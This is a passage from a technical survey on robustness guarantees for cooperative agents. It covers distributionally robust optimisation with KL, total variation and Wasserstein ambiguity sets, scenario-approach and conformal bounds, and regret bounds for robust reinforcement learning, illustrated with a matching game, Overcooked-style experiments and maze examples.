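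Varying the kitchen during training can prepare an agent for new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained with copies of themselves across many generated layouts worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a range of partners in one kitchen. They did so even in layouts they had never seen. The scenario distance cannot explain this gain because it compares only partners within the same game.

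*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the worst-case measurement. The researchers had a language model describe different ways of playing and turn each description into a program, then trained an agent with these programs as partners. The test partners were scripts written in advance without a language model, and the language model never saw their behavior. For each of five runs, the researchers recorded the agent's reward with the test partner it did worst with. In *Overcooked* this averaged 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best of four earlier methods and 0 for two of them.

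The mean of 31.2 had a standard deviation of 44.6, so some runs must have ended with a worst case close to zero. The best earlier method scored lower but much more consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another earlier method averaged 2.3, although it used the same rule as Teiletche and colleagues for practising more often with difficult partners. Its training population was different, which suggests that extra practice with the hardest partners helps only if the population contains the right ones. Teiletche and colleagues measure the variety of their population by comparing the written descriptions with each other. This doesn't measure the distance from the training partners to the test scripts, so their results cannot be compared with the bound either.

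## Assumptions about nature's distribution

A single strange partner, however rare, can force ε up for a whole net. A developer who can assume something about nature's distribution ν, such as that strange partners are rare, can often prove more. But some standard assumptions exclude new scenarios altogether, and others treat a slightly unfamiliar partner like a completely different one.

### Comparing distributions over scenarios

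In the matching game, suppose the training prior β puts all its weight on the partner who plays A with probability 0.6, while every partner in deployment plays A with probability 0.55. One common measure of the difference between ν and β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(ν,β) = Σ_σ ν(σ) log(ν(σ)/β(σ))

Here ν assigns probability 1 to the 0.55 partner and β assigns it 0, so the divergence is infinite. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions have no scenario in common.

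The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the scenarios are. If β is a set of sand piles, one on each training scenario, and someone has to move the sand to form ν, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the best plan. If travel is measured by the scenario distance d, all the sand goes from the 0.6 partner to the 0.55 partner, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

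| Partners in deployment (β is all on the 0.6 partner) | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Wasserstein | Utility of always playing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 99% at 0.6, 1% always B | Infinite | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.594 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.55 | Infinite | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| All at 0.55 | Infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| All always B | Infinite | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

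The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if any new partner can appear. Total variation depends on how many partners are new but not on how the new ones behave. Only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes the 0.55 partner from the one who always plays B.

The infinite values come from treating each partner as an indivisible point. If the developer instead compares how the 0.55 and 0.6 partners choose between A and B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.005. The divergence can therefore be useful for comparing behaviour within a scenario even when it doesn't help compare distributions over scenarios.

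### Sets of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions that do best under the least favourable distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field and traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Worst-case training is an example in which the ambiguity set contains all priors on Σ.

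Restricting nature to a smaller set of priors gives a higher worst-case guarantee. Villin and colleagues mention that a developer with a prior belief about partners could restrict nature to a ball around that belief, though they allow all priors for simplicity. Suppose always playing A earns 0.9 with one training partner and 0.6 with the other, and the ball has radius 0.1 in total variation around a uniform prior. If nature must stay within Σ, it can raise the 0.6 partner's share only from 50% to 60%, so always playing A earns at least 0.72 on average instead of 0.6. This guarantee still covers only the two training partners.

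Whether a ball can reach beyond Σ depends on the measure that defines it. Many ambiguity sets use a φ-divergence, which has the form

D(ν,β) = Σ_σ β(σ) φ(ν(σ)/β(σ))

for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Putting probability δ on a scenario that β excludes adds δ times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where φ(t) = t log t, this limit is infinite, and the same is true of the χ²-divergence, where φ(t) = (t − 1)². A ball of any finite radius then contains only distributions on the original scenarios. If β consists of N recorded partners, every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around it is a reweighting of those N partners. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, add that the structural assumptions needed to get around this are often hard to justify from the data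 and bring in further uncertainty about the model.

Other φ-divergences have the opposite problem. If the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are reversed (a measure also known as Burg entropy), a ball of radius r lets nature move up to 1 − e^(−r) of the probability to new scenarios, or about 5% for r = 0.05. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that this limit is the same however extreme the new scenarios are. In the matching game, nature would put all of this probability on the always-B partner. A total variation ball that is not confined to Σ has the same property. If ν is within q of some prior on Σ, the guarantee is (1 − q)v + q·u_min, which is also the bound when a share q of scenarios is completely unknown.

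Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference with photographs. A camera that loses contrast turns a true image into a slightly greyer one, and the observer knows only how many pixels of the grey image have each of 256 brightness levels. The true image has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 5.05 from this record, while an image too dark to make out has a divergence of only 2.33. Any Kullback–Leibler ball large enough to include the true image therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include only the true image. A φ-divergence such as Kullback–Leibler compares the number of pixels at each brightness level separately, without accounting for how alike neighbouring levels look.

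*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets as the canonical examples of ambiguity sets built around a reference distribution. Only the Wasserstein family matches the assumption of a developer who expects new but similar partners.

### A floor from the average distance

Let L be the constant of the scenario bound, so that a change of partner at distance ε costs at most Lε. Write d(σ,Σ) for the distance from scenario σ to the nearest training scenario. The maximin policy earns at least v in that training scenario and therefore at least v − L·d(σ,Σ) in σ. Averaging over nature's scenarios gives

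U(π*,ν) ≥ v − L × (average of d(σ,Σ) under ν)

A net replaces this average with the largest distance. In the matching game, L is 1/2. If 90% of deployed partners play A with probability 0.6 and 10% with probability 0.4, the largest distance is 0.4 and the net guarantees a utility of only 0.4. The average distance is 0.04, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.58, exactly what always playing A earns. The agent still earns only 0.4 with some partners, so the 0.58 guarantee is useful only if the developer cares about the average over deployments.

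The average distance is also the Wasserstein distance from ν to the nearest prior on Σ, since the best transport plan moves each of nature's scenarios to its closest training scenario. The developer therefore needs only that some prior on Σ resembles nature's distribution, and does not have to know which one.

If the developer does know such a prior β, the bound extends to average utility, which a net could not guarantee. For every policy π,

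U(π,ν) ≥ U(π,β) − L·W(ν,β)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn and colleagues give the general form of this inequality for any quantity that changes at a limited rate, and derive it from a duality theorem named after Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Suppose β is uniform over the 0.9 and 0.6 partners, and half of the deployed partners are at 0.88 and half at 0.55. The Wasserstein distance is the average of 0.04 and 0.1, or 0.07. Always playing A averages 0.75 in training, so it must average at least 0.715 in deployment, which is again exact. The floor v alone would give 0.565.

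A developer could also train directly against all distributions in a Wasserstein ball. Gao and Kleywegt show that when β is uniform over N scenarios and a worst distribution exists, nature can choose one that moves each training scenario to a single new place, except for at most one scenario that it splits in two. In effect, this replaces each training partner with a similar but less helpful one.

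This extra training helps little when the ball is small. Bartl and colleagues prove that, for smooth problems, the best of the original solutions is as good as a newly optimised one, up to terms that shrink faster than the radius. The same holds in the matching game with β on the 0.6 partner. If the agent plays A with probability p of at least 1/2, it earns 0.4 + 0.2p under β, and a ball of radius r lets nature subtract r(p − 1/2). Always playing A is best for every r below 0.2. Above 0.2, nature can bring in partners who favour B, and the agent should flip a coin. Bartl and colleagues also use the slope of the loss at the chosen decision to calculate how fast the worst case deteriorates. This slope is zero for the coin flip, whereas L is the same for every policy.

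None of this helps if typical partners are far from Σ. In a game with 20 states and two actions, there are about a million deterministic partners, and any two are at distance 2. If nature picks one at random and the training set contains ten, the average distance from the partner to the training set is almost exactly 2.

### When a few scenarios are far away

The average-distance bound can charge more for a distant partner than the agent could possibly lose. Suppose instead that a share δ of nature's scenarios is far from Σ and the rest lie within ε of it. The agent earns at least v − Lε in the nearby scenarios and at least u_min in the others, so

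U(π*,ν) ≥ (1 − δ)(v − Lε) + δ·u_min

With v = 0.6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the matching game, this is 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225. The average-distance bound gives the same figure if the distant partners always play B and the others are exactly 0.1 away, because the bound for an always-B partner already equals the lowest possible utility.

The two bounds can differ greatly in longer games. For example, in a task of 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, L is 105. If the floor on Σ is 12, and 95% of partners are within 0.01 of the training set while 5% are at distance 2, the average distance is about 0.11 and the average-distance bound falls to about 0.5. The mixed bound is 0.95 × (12 − 1.05), or about 10.4. It is higher because it counts a distant partner as a score of zero, whereas the average-distance bound in effect counts one as a large negative score.

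*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies ambiguity sets of this shape. Each set contains the distributions that result from moving every point of a reference distribution by at most ε, then moving a share ρ of the probability anywhere. The paper gives pixel-level changes to images as an example of the first kind of shift and changes in a population as an example of the second. The mixed bound assumes that ν belongs to such a set around some prior on Σ, with ρ = δ.

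The earlier check with 100 randomly recruited partners can provide a value for δ. If all 100 are within 0.1 of Σ, the 95% confidence limit on δ is about 3%, which gives a guarantee of about 0.53 in the matching game.

### Learners that start from a wrong prior

So far the policy has been fixed before deployment. A learner that updates its beliefs during deployment might recover from a wrong prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) examines this for Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. Before each choice, the learner draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. It then updates its beliefs using the reward it receives.

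Suppose the learner's prior differs by ε in total variation from the distribution that generates the true worlds, and average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over a horizon of H choices, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior then earns at most 2H²ε less than it would with the right one. The bound grows with the square of H because the wrong prior changes each choice with probability at most about 2ε. Over H choices, the two learners therefore make different choices at some point with probability at most 2Hε, and after that their total rewards can differ by as much as H. For a policy that does not depend on the prior, only the change in worlds would affect the reward, by at most Hε.

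Because total reward cannot exceed H, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H). The prior must be within 0.05 of the truth for ten choices, and within 0.005 for a hundred. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound is the best possible up to a constant factor, so a finer general analysis would not relax this requirement much. The result suits short tasks with a well-estimated prior, such as recommending a few articles to a new visitor before they leave a news site.

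If the supports are disjoint, ε is 1 and the bound is 2H², which is always more than the learner could lose. The bound is the same whether or not the true partner is similar to those in the prior. For example, suppose a learner plays the matching game H times with one partner, and its prior contains only the 0.9 and 0.6 partners. Both favour A, so the learner always plays A. This is the right choice with a partner at 0.55, so the wrong prior doesn't reduce its reward. But the learner earns 0 in every round with the always-B partner, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

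The learner would have recovered if its prior had given the always-B partner even a small positive probability. Suppose that probability is 0.001 and the 0.6 partner has the rest. The always-B partner is 2.5 times as likely as the 0.6 partner to play B in each round, so after eight rounds of B the learner considers the always-B partner more likely. Simchowitz and colleagues informally call this condition a "grain of truth", and it is sufficient when the horizon is very long.

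The theorem requires a learner whose choices change only slightly when its beliefs change slightly. In the paper's counterexample, an algorithm always takes a certain action if its prior gives any nonzero probability to a world where that action is best. Worst-case training is sensitive in the same way, because adding the always-B partner to Σ changes the maximin policy from always playing A to a coin flip, however unlikely the developer thinks that partner is.

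### Scenarios drawn at random

Closeness is not needed if we assume instead that the developer draws N test scenarios independently from ν itself, for instance by recruiting partners at random from the people who will use the system. The sample still does not have the same support as ν, and if partners vary continuously, the next one will almost certainly not be in the sample.

If the developer fixed a policy before drawing the sample, and one more scenario is then drawn from ν, each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be the one where the policy does worst, because they all come from the same distribution. The chance that the new scenario is worse than all N sampled ones is therefore 1/(N + 1), or less if ties are possible. With 99 sampled partners, it is at most 1%. Aolaritei and colleagues describe the general version of this argument, conformal prediction, which uses the ranking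 of past errors to set a limit for the next one. The argument requires only that the order of the scenarios carry no information.

The 1/(N + 1) figure is an average over all samples the developer might have drawn, so a statement about the actual sample needs a confidence level. If a share α of nature's scenarios is worse than everything in the sample, the chance that the sample missed all of them is at most (1 − α)^N. With 100 scenarios, α is at most 3% with 95% confidence. If the lowest utility in the sample is 0.6 and no utility can be negative, the expected utility under ν is then at least 0.97 × 0.6, or about 0.58, though the agent's utility could be as low as zero in the remaining 3%.

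In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, for example, the uniform agent's lowest score with 512 test partners drawn at random after training was 2.48. Another partner drawn the same way has at most a 1 in 513 chance of producing a lower score. This is consistent with the agent's worst possible score being at most 2.00 over all partners within the same distance, because partners who would bring it that low are very rare under random sampling.

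The ten new cooking partners support a weaker conclusion. If they were independent draws, the next partner would have a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than all of them. But these partners learned in groups and adapted to each other, so they are not independent.

### Policies optimised on the sample

The ranking argument fails if the developer uses the same sample to choose the policy. Suppose every partner in the matching game wears a unique number and always plays the side that an independent coin flip assigned to it. A policy that memorises the numbers and sides of N training partners earns 1 with each, so its floor on Σ is 1. With new partners it can only guess, and it earns 0 with about half of them however large N is.

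The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, corrects for this by taking account of how much the sample could influence the solution. Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, give the classical result for convex problems. Suppose the solution consists of k numbers and has to satisfy one constraint for each of N sampled scenarios. Under mild conditions, including a unique solution, the chance that it violates the constraints of more than a share α of all scenarios is at most

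Σ C(N,i) α^i (1 − α)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. Averaged over possible samples, the violated share is at most k/(N + 1). For k = 1 this is the same figure as for a policy fixed beforehand.

Worst-case training has the required form in small games. In one round of the matching game, the developer chooses the probability p of playing A and the floor v to maximize v while keeping utility at least v with every sampled partner. These two variables make k equal to 2, so with 100 sampled partners, the average share of partners with whom utility falls below the floor is at most 2/101.

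For three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, utility is linear if the developer describes the policy by the probabilities of the agent's own sequences of actions. This description has 21 free numbers, one for each possible history, and the floor is the 22nd. The developer would need about 2,200 partners drawn from nature to reduce the average share of partners against whom the policy scores below the floor to 1%. Games of hundreds of steps have too many histories for the bound to be useful.

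Neural networks also violate the assumption of convexity. Newer results use the number of scenarios that determined the solution instead of the number of variables. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Peng, Chen and Johansson, 2025) extends these results to games in which random draws restrict both players' moves. The paper defines a "support list" as a part of the sample that gives the same solution as the whole sample and from which no scenario can be dropped without changing that solution. The sample's complexity is the size of its smallest support list.

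A support list is different from the support of a prior. With training partners at 0.9 and 0.6, a uniform prior has both in its support, but the support list contains only the 0.6 partner, because training on that partner alone leads to the same policy and floor. Even the support of a worst-case prior can differ from the support list. If the sample contains two identical 0.6 partners, a worst-case prior may split its weight between them, while the list needs only one.

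Peng and colleagues prove two kinds of bound. The tighter one applies to methods with a consistency property, meaning that the solution stays the same when scenarios it already handles are added and changes when one it fails is added. They prove that approximately stationary points, the kind of solution gradient methods look for, have this property when each player's set of strategies is convex. An exact maximin policy also has it if the developer breaks ties by a fixed rule. They show that the property can fail in games solved in sequence, where one player commits first, because new scenarios also restrict the second player's replies. For such games they use a looser bound from 2018, which requires only that the solution satisfy every sampled constraint.

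The guarantees for a sample of 100 scenarios at 95% confidence differ considerably.

| How the developer chose the policy | Largest share of nature's scenarios below the lowest utility in the sample |
|---|---|
| Fixed before drawing the sample | 3.0% |
| Exact solution of a linear problem with two variables | 4.7% |
| Consistent method, complexity 1 | 6.6% |
| Any method, complexity 1 | 11.6% |
| Any method, complexity 10 | 34.5% |
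| Any method, complexity 100 | 100% |

In a numerical test with up to 100 scenarios and 200 repetitions, Peng and colleagues never saw the looser bound violated.

The last row of the table probably applies to deep reinforcement learning. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues kept sampling every training partner, so each partner influenced the network's final weights. Leaving any one out would produce a slightly different network, so the complexity would equal the sample size. A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some of the random draws until training is over. The policy is then fixed before it is tested on them, so the first row applies regardless of the training method.

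### Draws from another distribution

All these guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the sample. A developer who generates partners with a training procedure learns how the agent will perform with other partners from that procedure. To extend the result to nature, the developer needs another assumption.

A larger sample does not remove the need for an assumption about nature's distribution. Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, point out that sampling never explores "holes", regions with zero probability under the sampling distribution. As the sample grows, the worst observed case approaches the worst case outside the holes. To ensure that this is the true worst case, they assume full support, meaning that every open region has positive probability. Even then, convergence can be slow. In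 one of their test problems, the least favourable parameters lie in the inner half of an n-dimensional cube along every dimension, and a uniform draw lands there with probability 1 in 2^n. At 20 dimensions, this is less than one draw in a million.

If the sampling distribution and ν overlap, a bound on the divergence between them limits the share of nature's scenarios that fall below the observed floor. Suppose at most 3% of the sampling distribution's scenarios fall below that floor. If no scenario is more than three times as common in nature as in the sampling distribution, at most 9% of nature's scenarios do. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from the sampling distribution is at most 0.1, the limit is about 13%. Lam and Li use translations of this kind, which fail in the same case as before. If nature's scenarios lie in a hole in the sampling distribution, the divergence is infinite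 and the limit is 100%.

The two-step sets of Aolaritei and colleagues provide a usable correction for partners who are new but similar. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies it to planning in changed environments. The correction adds ρ, the share that can move anywhere, to the share of failures, and lowers the threshold by the largest change that the small shift ε can cause, here Lε. In the matching game, suppose at most 3% of the sampling distribution's partners bring the agent below 0.6. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, at most 8% of nature's partners bring it below 0.55, so its expected utility is at least 0.92 × 0.55, or about 0.51.

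A developer who simulates partners can also choose which distribution to sample from. Lam and Li consider the case where the true distribution belongs to a known family, such as partners described by a few preferences, and the developer has estimated its parameters from limited data. Sampling from a wider mixture that reflects uncertainty about the parameters can then reach the same guarantee with fewer draws than sampling from the best estimate. The guarantee depends on the family being right. If real partners differ in a trait that the family leaves out, they may fall outside the support of every mixture the developer could choose.

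## States that training never reaches

Even when a developer correctly assumes that deployment is close to training, the agent may encounter states it never visited in training. The utility bounds for nearby scenarios still hold, because they apply to every policy, but the agent has had no chance to learn what to do in the new states. Lu, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024, revised July 2026) that never visiting some states in training can make the best robust policy impossible to learn.

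### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process allows these probabilities to vary within limits. Lu and colleagues allow any distribution P within total variation distance ρ to replace the training distribution P* for each state s and action a, with the replacement chosen separately for every state, action and step. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected total reward under any allowed replacements, over an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. A change of partner at scenario distance ε moves the next-state probabilities by at most ε/2 in total variation, so setting ρ = ε/2 covers every such change.

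The learner plays K episodes in the training environment and may change its policy after each one. Its cumulative regret is the sum, over the episodes, of the best robust value minus the robust value of the policy it used. Average regret per episode tends to zero if the learner converges to the best robust policy, so a learner whose cumulative regret grows in proportion to K does not converge to that policy.

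### A good state and a bad state

Lu and colleagues' example has three steps and two states, one good and one bad. The agent starts in the good state and earns 1 for each step there and 0 for each step in the bad state. In training, an agent in the good state always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q, but the learner does not know which action is which.

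Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1. Every training episode earns 3 and never shows the bad state. In the worst case, however, nature moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 at each step, and lowers the chances of returning to 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that picks the better action in the bad state has a robust value of

1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79

where 1.9 is the value of being in the good state with two steps left. Picking the worse action gives 2.75.

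The training data look the same whichever action is better, so the learner can only guess. In at least one of the two versions of the environment, it will pick the worse action at least half the time on average. Its expected regret over K episodes in that version is therefore at least ρ(p − q)K/2, or 0.02 per episode with these numbers. Lu and colleagues then join H copies of the example end to end, which multiplies the regret by H and gives a lower bound of order ρHK.

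The loss per episode is small here, but no amount of training reduces it. The learner still has a guarantee, because even a policy that earns nothing after falling into the bad state has a robust value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which a developer can calculate without ever seeing that state. The agent cannot learn from training how to earn the remaining 0.08.

The problem remains if training can reach the bad state but almost never does. Lu and colleagues consider a version in which the agent slips from the good state to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), or about once in a million steps for H = 20. The learner then needs a number of episodes exponential in H to learn anything about the bad state. Dong and colleagues had claimed regret of order √K for environments where training can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof.

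### Learning with a simulator

Most earlier theory assumed a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With it, the learner can start in the bad state and try each action 20 times, which is almost always enough to tell a 90% chance of returning from a 50% chance. Other work assumed recorded data that covered the states that matter in deployment. Two papers from 2021 studied learning by interaction but assumed that the learner already had a policy that explores well.

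These assumptions are still common. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, relies on independent samples from every state and action. This is less reasonable for training with people than for a physics simulator that the developer can reset to any position, because the developer can't reset people to an arbitrary point in a shared task. Even with the simulator, the developer still has to think of the positions that matter.

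Many earlier papers also helped to hide the problem by defining total variation as a φ-divergence and requiring every next state under P to have positive probability under P*. In the example, the good state always leads to itself in training, so under this definition nature cannot change that transition, however large ρ is. The robust value is then 3, and the bad state is irrelevant. Lu and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences without this requirement, so nature can move probability ρ to a state that never follows the current one in training. They also prove that the usual formula for the worst case still holds, which extends the earlier simulator results to new states.

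### When the lowest value is zero

Let V(s′) be the robust value of continuing from state s′. To make the average of V as low as possible, nature takes a share ρ of the probability away from the best next states and gives it to the worst state in the whole environment. The worst-case average is therefore

(1 − ρ) × (average of V over the worst 1 − ρ of training outcomes) + ρ × (lowest V of any state)

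The learner can estimate the first term from training, but the second may depend on a state it has never visited. Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value is zero, which removes the second term.

A failure state, where the agent earns nothing and cannot escape, satisfies this assumption. The dropped crate in the earlier carrying task is an example. Nature sends all the probability it moves to the failure state, where there is nothing to learn because every action is equally worthless. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, no transition to any other state is then more likely than it was in training. The assumption also holds for a state that earns nothing but that the agent can escape in training with probability at most ρ, because nature can remove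 that chance and the robust value is still zero.

The remaining term also equals (1 − ρ) times the lowest average of V over all distributions that make no next state more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training. For ρ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.11 times. These distributions include only next states that occur in training, and the factor of 0.9 discounts the future at every step.

Probability ratios multiply over an episode. If nature could double the probability of a transition at each of 20 steps, a state could become about a million times as common as in training. With ρ = 0.5, the discount cancels this growth by halving the weight of the future at each step. Lu and colleagues also use the equivalence in the other direction, to solve problems with bounded ratios and a discount factor of at most 1 − ρ.

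Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts and adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so that the agent explores them. With S states and A actions, it finds a policy within ε of the best robust value after a number of episodes of order

min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε²

up to logarithmic factors. When ρ is 0, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger ρ makes learning easier: for H = 20, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the number of episodes by a factor of ten. The reason is that nature sends the agent to the failure state with probability ρ at each step, so rewards more than about 1/ρ steps ahead hardly count. It also means that no policy can have a robust value above 1/ρ, however long the episode is.

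### How often failure is final

Lu and colleagues apply the method to a shop that decides how much stock to order in each period. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods. The shop pays for placing orders, holding stock and keeping customers waiting, and its reward falls from 1 to 0 as these costs rise to their maximum. The demand distribution in deployment may differ from the one in training by up to ρ in total variation.

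This model satisfies the assumption by construction. Lu and colleagues merge all backlogs beyond a chosen limit into one failure state, where the shop incurs the maximum cost in every remaining period. They justify the limit with storage capacity, service requirements and contracts, and call the maximum cost a conservative simplification. A real shop with a large backlog could place an emergency order and recover, but the model treats the backlog as permanent, so the shop doesn't learn how to recover.

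The robust set also includes transitions that no change in demand could produce. With full shelves, even the highest demand in the model may be too low to push the shop past its backlog limit in one period. Lu and colleagues still allow every transition distribution within ρ of the training one, including those with a direct jump to failure. Over 52 weeks with ρ = 0.05, such jumps alone limit the robust value of every ordering policy to about 17.7 out of 52. The guarantee is valid, but it may be far below what the shop would earn under any possible change in demand.

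The assumption is more realistic when failure ends the task, as when a robot breaks or a gambler runs out of money. Lu and colleagues add that it suits tasks with sparse rewards, where many states may be worth nothing. It does not suit tasks where the agent can recover from every setback, such as the example with the good and bad states.

A developer could add an artificial failure state to such a task, but this changes the problem whenever ρ is above zero. In the example, nature would send the agent to the failure state instead of the bad one, and every policy would have a robust value of 2.71. The learner would have no regret, but it would still not have learned what to do if deployment led to the bad state.

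### Other robust sets

He et al. replace the failure state with a condition on how often the agent visits each state. For every policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state in the worst case by the same probability in training. The largest of these ratios, C, measures how poorly training covers the worst case. In the example with the good and bad states, C is infinite. When C is finite, their algorithm has regret of order √(CK) over K episodes, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, and they prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on C and K.

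The result covers balls defined by total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the χ²-divergence, as well as a version that allows any transition but penalizes departures from training. The Kullback–Leibler and χ² balls exclude entirely new states, but they can still make rare states common. He et al. construct environments with A actions in which C is 4^A and every algorithm has regret of at least order 2^A√K.

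Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, object that a developer cannot know C in advance. Their bounds for Kullback–Leibler and χ² balls need neither a small C nor a failure state, and they argue that rarely visited states cause no difficulty with these divergences.

A simple task shows that this is not true in general. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors only if 20 fair coins in a row land heads. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If any coin lands tails, the agent exits with a reward of 1. Training reaches the doors about once in a million episodes. A χ² ball of radius 1 around the distribution of each coin flip includes certain heads, so in the worst case the agent always has to choose a door. A learner that has never seen the doors can only guess, which gives an expected reward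 of 0.5 instead of 1.

Each extra coin doubles the number of episodes needed to see the doors. Ghosh and colleagues' χ² bound grows only polynomially with the length of the episode and the number of states, so it fails when there are enough coins. Their Kullback–Leibler bound holds in this example because the number of episodes it requires includes a factor of exp(2H²). For a 20-step episode, that factor is about 10^347, so the bound offers no practical assurance. In the task with 20 coins, C is about a million, which correctly reflects the difficulty.

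The same obstacle arises with several learning agents. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that with total variation balls, regret can grow in proportion to K and with the number of joint actions, up to a limit set by the horizon. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) obtains better rates for large state spaces, but it assumes failure states for total variation and a bounded ratio like C. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) also needs conditions that link the states in the training data to those the agents would visit in the worst case.

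## Scenarios that adversarial training ignores, rarely sees or never sees

An agent can lack experience of a whole scenario even when it belongs to the training set Σ. In worst-case training, the agent practises scenarios drawn from nature's prior, and the worst-case prior β* may give many scenarios in Σ no weight. The agent's utility in those scenarios is still at least the floor v, but training does nothing to raise it further.

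Suppose the agent in the matching game can recognise its two training partners. One flips a coin, and the other wears a red hat and always plays A. No policy earns more than 0.5 with the coin flipper, so v is 0.5 and β* puts all its weight on that partner. With the second partner, an agent that plays A whenever it sees the hat earns 1, while an agent that ignores the hat and flips a coin earns 0.5. Both policies are maximin. The agent never sees the hat when training under β*, so it is a matter of chance which of these agents the developer gets.

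Minimising worst-case regret solves this example. Every policy has zero regret with the coin flipper, so nature moves its weight to the partner in the hat until the agent learns to play A. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this objective has a similar weakness when some regret is unavoidable.

### Regret that cannot fall

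Their example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for choosing the wrong end. It minimizes its worst-case regret by flipping a coin, which earns 0 on average where 1 was possible, so its regret is 1.0 in both mazes.

The training set also contains ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so at equilibrium nature chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze. An agent that flips a coin in the T-mazes therefore achieves minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. Beukman and colleagues call this problem "regret stagnation".

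The paper's remedy is to solve the game repeatedly. After the first solution, the agent's behaviour is fixed for every history that can arise in the scenarios nature played. Nature then plays again with only the remaining scenarios, and the agent can change only what it does after other histories. This repeats until nature has played every scenario. In the example, the first round fixes the coin flip. The ordinary mazes look different from the T-mazes, so the agent can still learn them in later rounds.

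Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the lowest possible worst-case regret over the whole training set. Regret also stays the same in the scenarios already played, and the worst-case regret in the others does not rise, because the agent can always keep its previous policy. The final policy is also consistent with Bayesian reasoning, in that after any history that can occur, it acts optimally for some belief about which scenario it is in.

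The final policy may still not achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret on the scenarios left for later rounds, because it must keep the choices made in earlier ones. Suppose a third T-maze looks like the other two, has its goal on the left, and gives a reward of 0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure. Nature ignores it in the first round, so the agent has to flip a coin there too and has a regret of 0.5. Its regret in this maze stays at 0.5 even if nearly every T-maze in deployment is of this kind.

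The argument does not depend on regret, so the same procedure works for utility. The procedure would have helped the maximin agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which hardly ever encountered cooperation in training.

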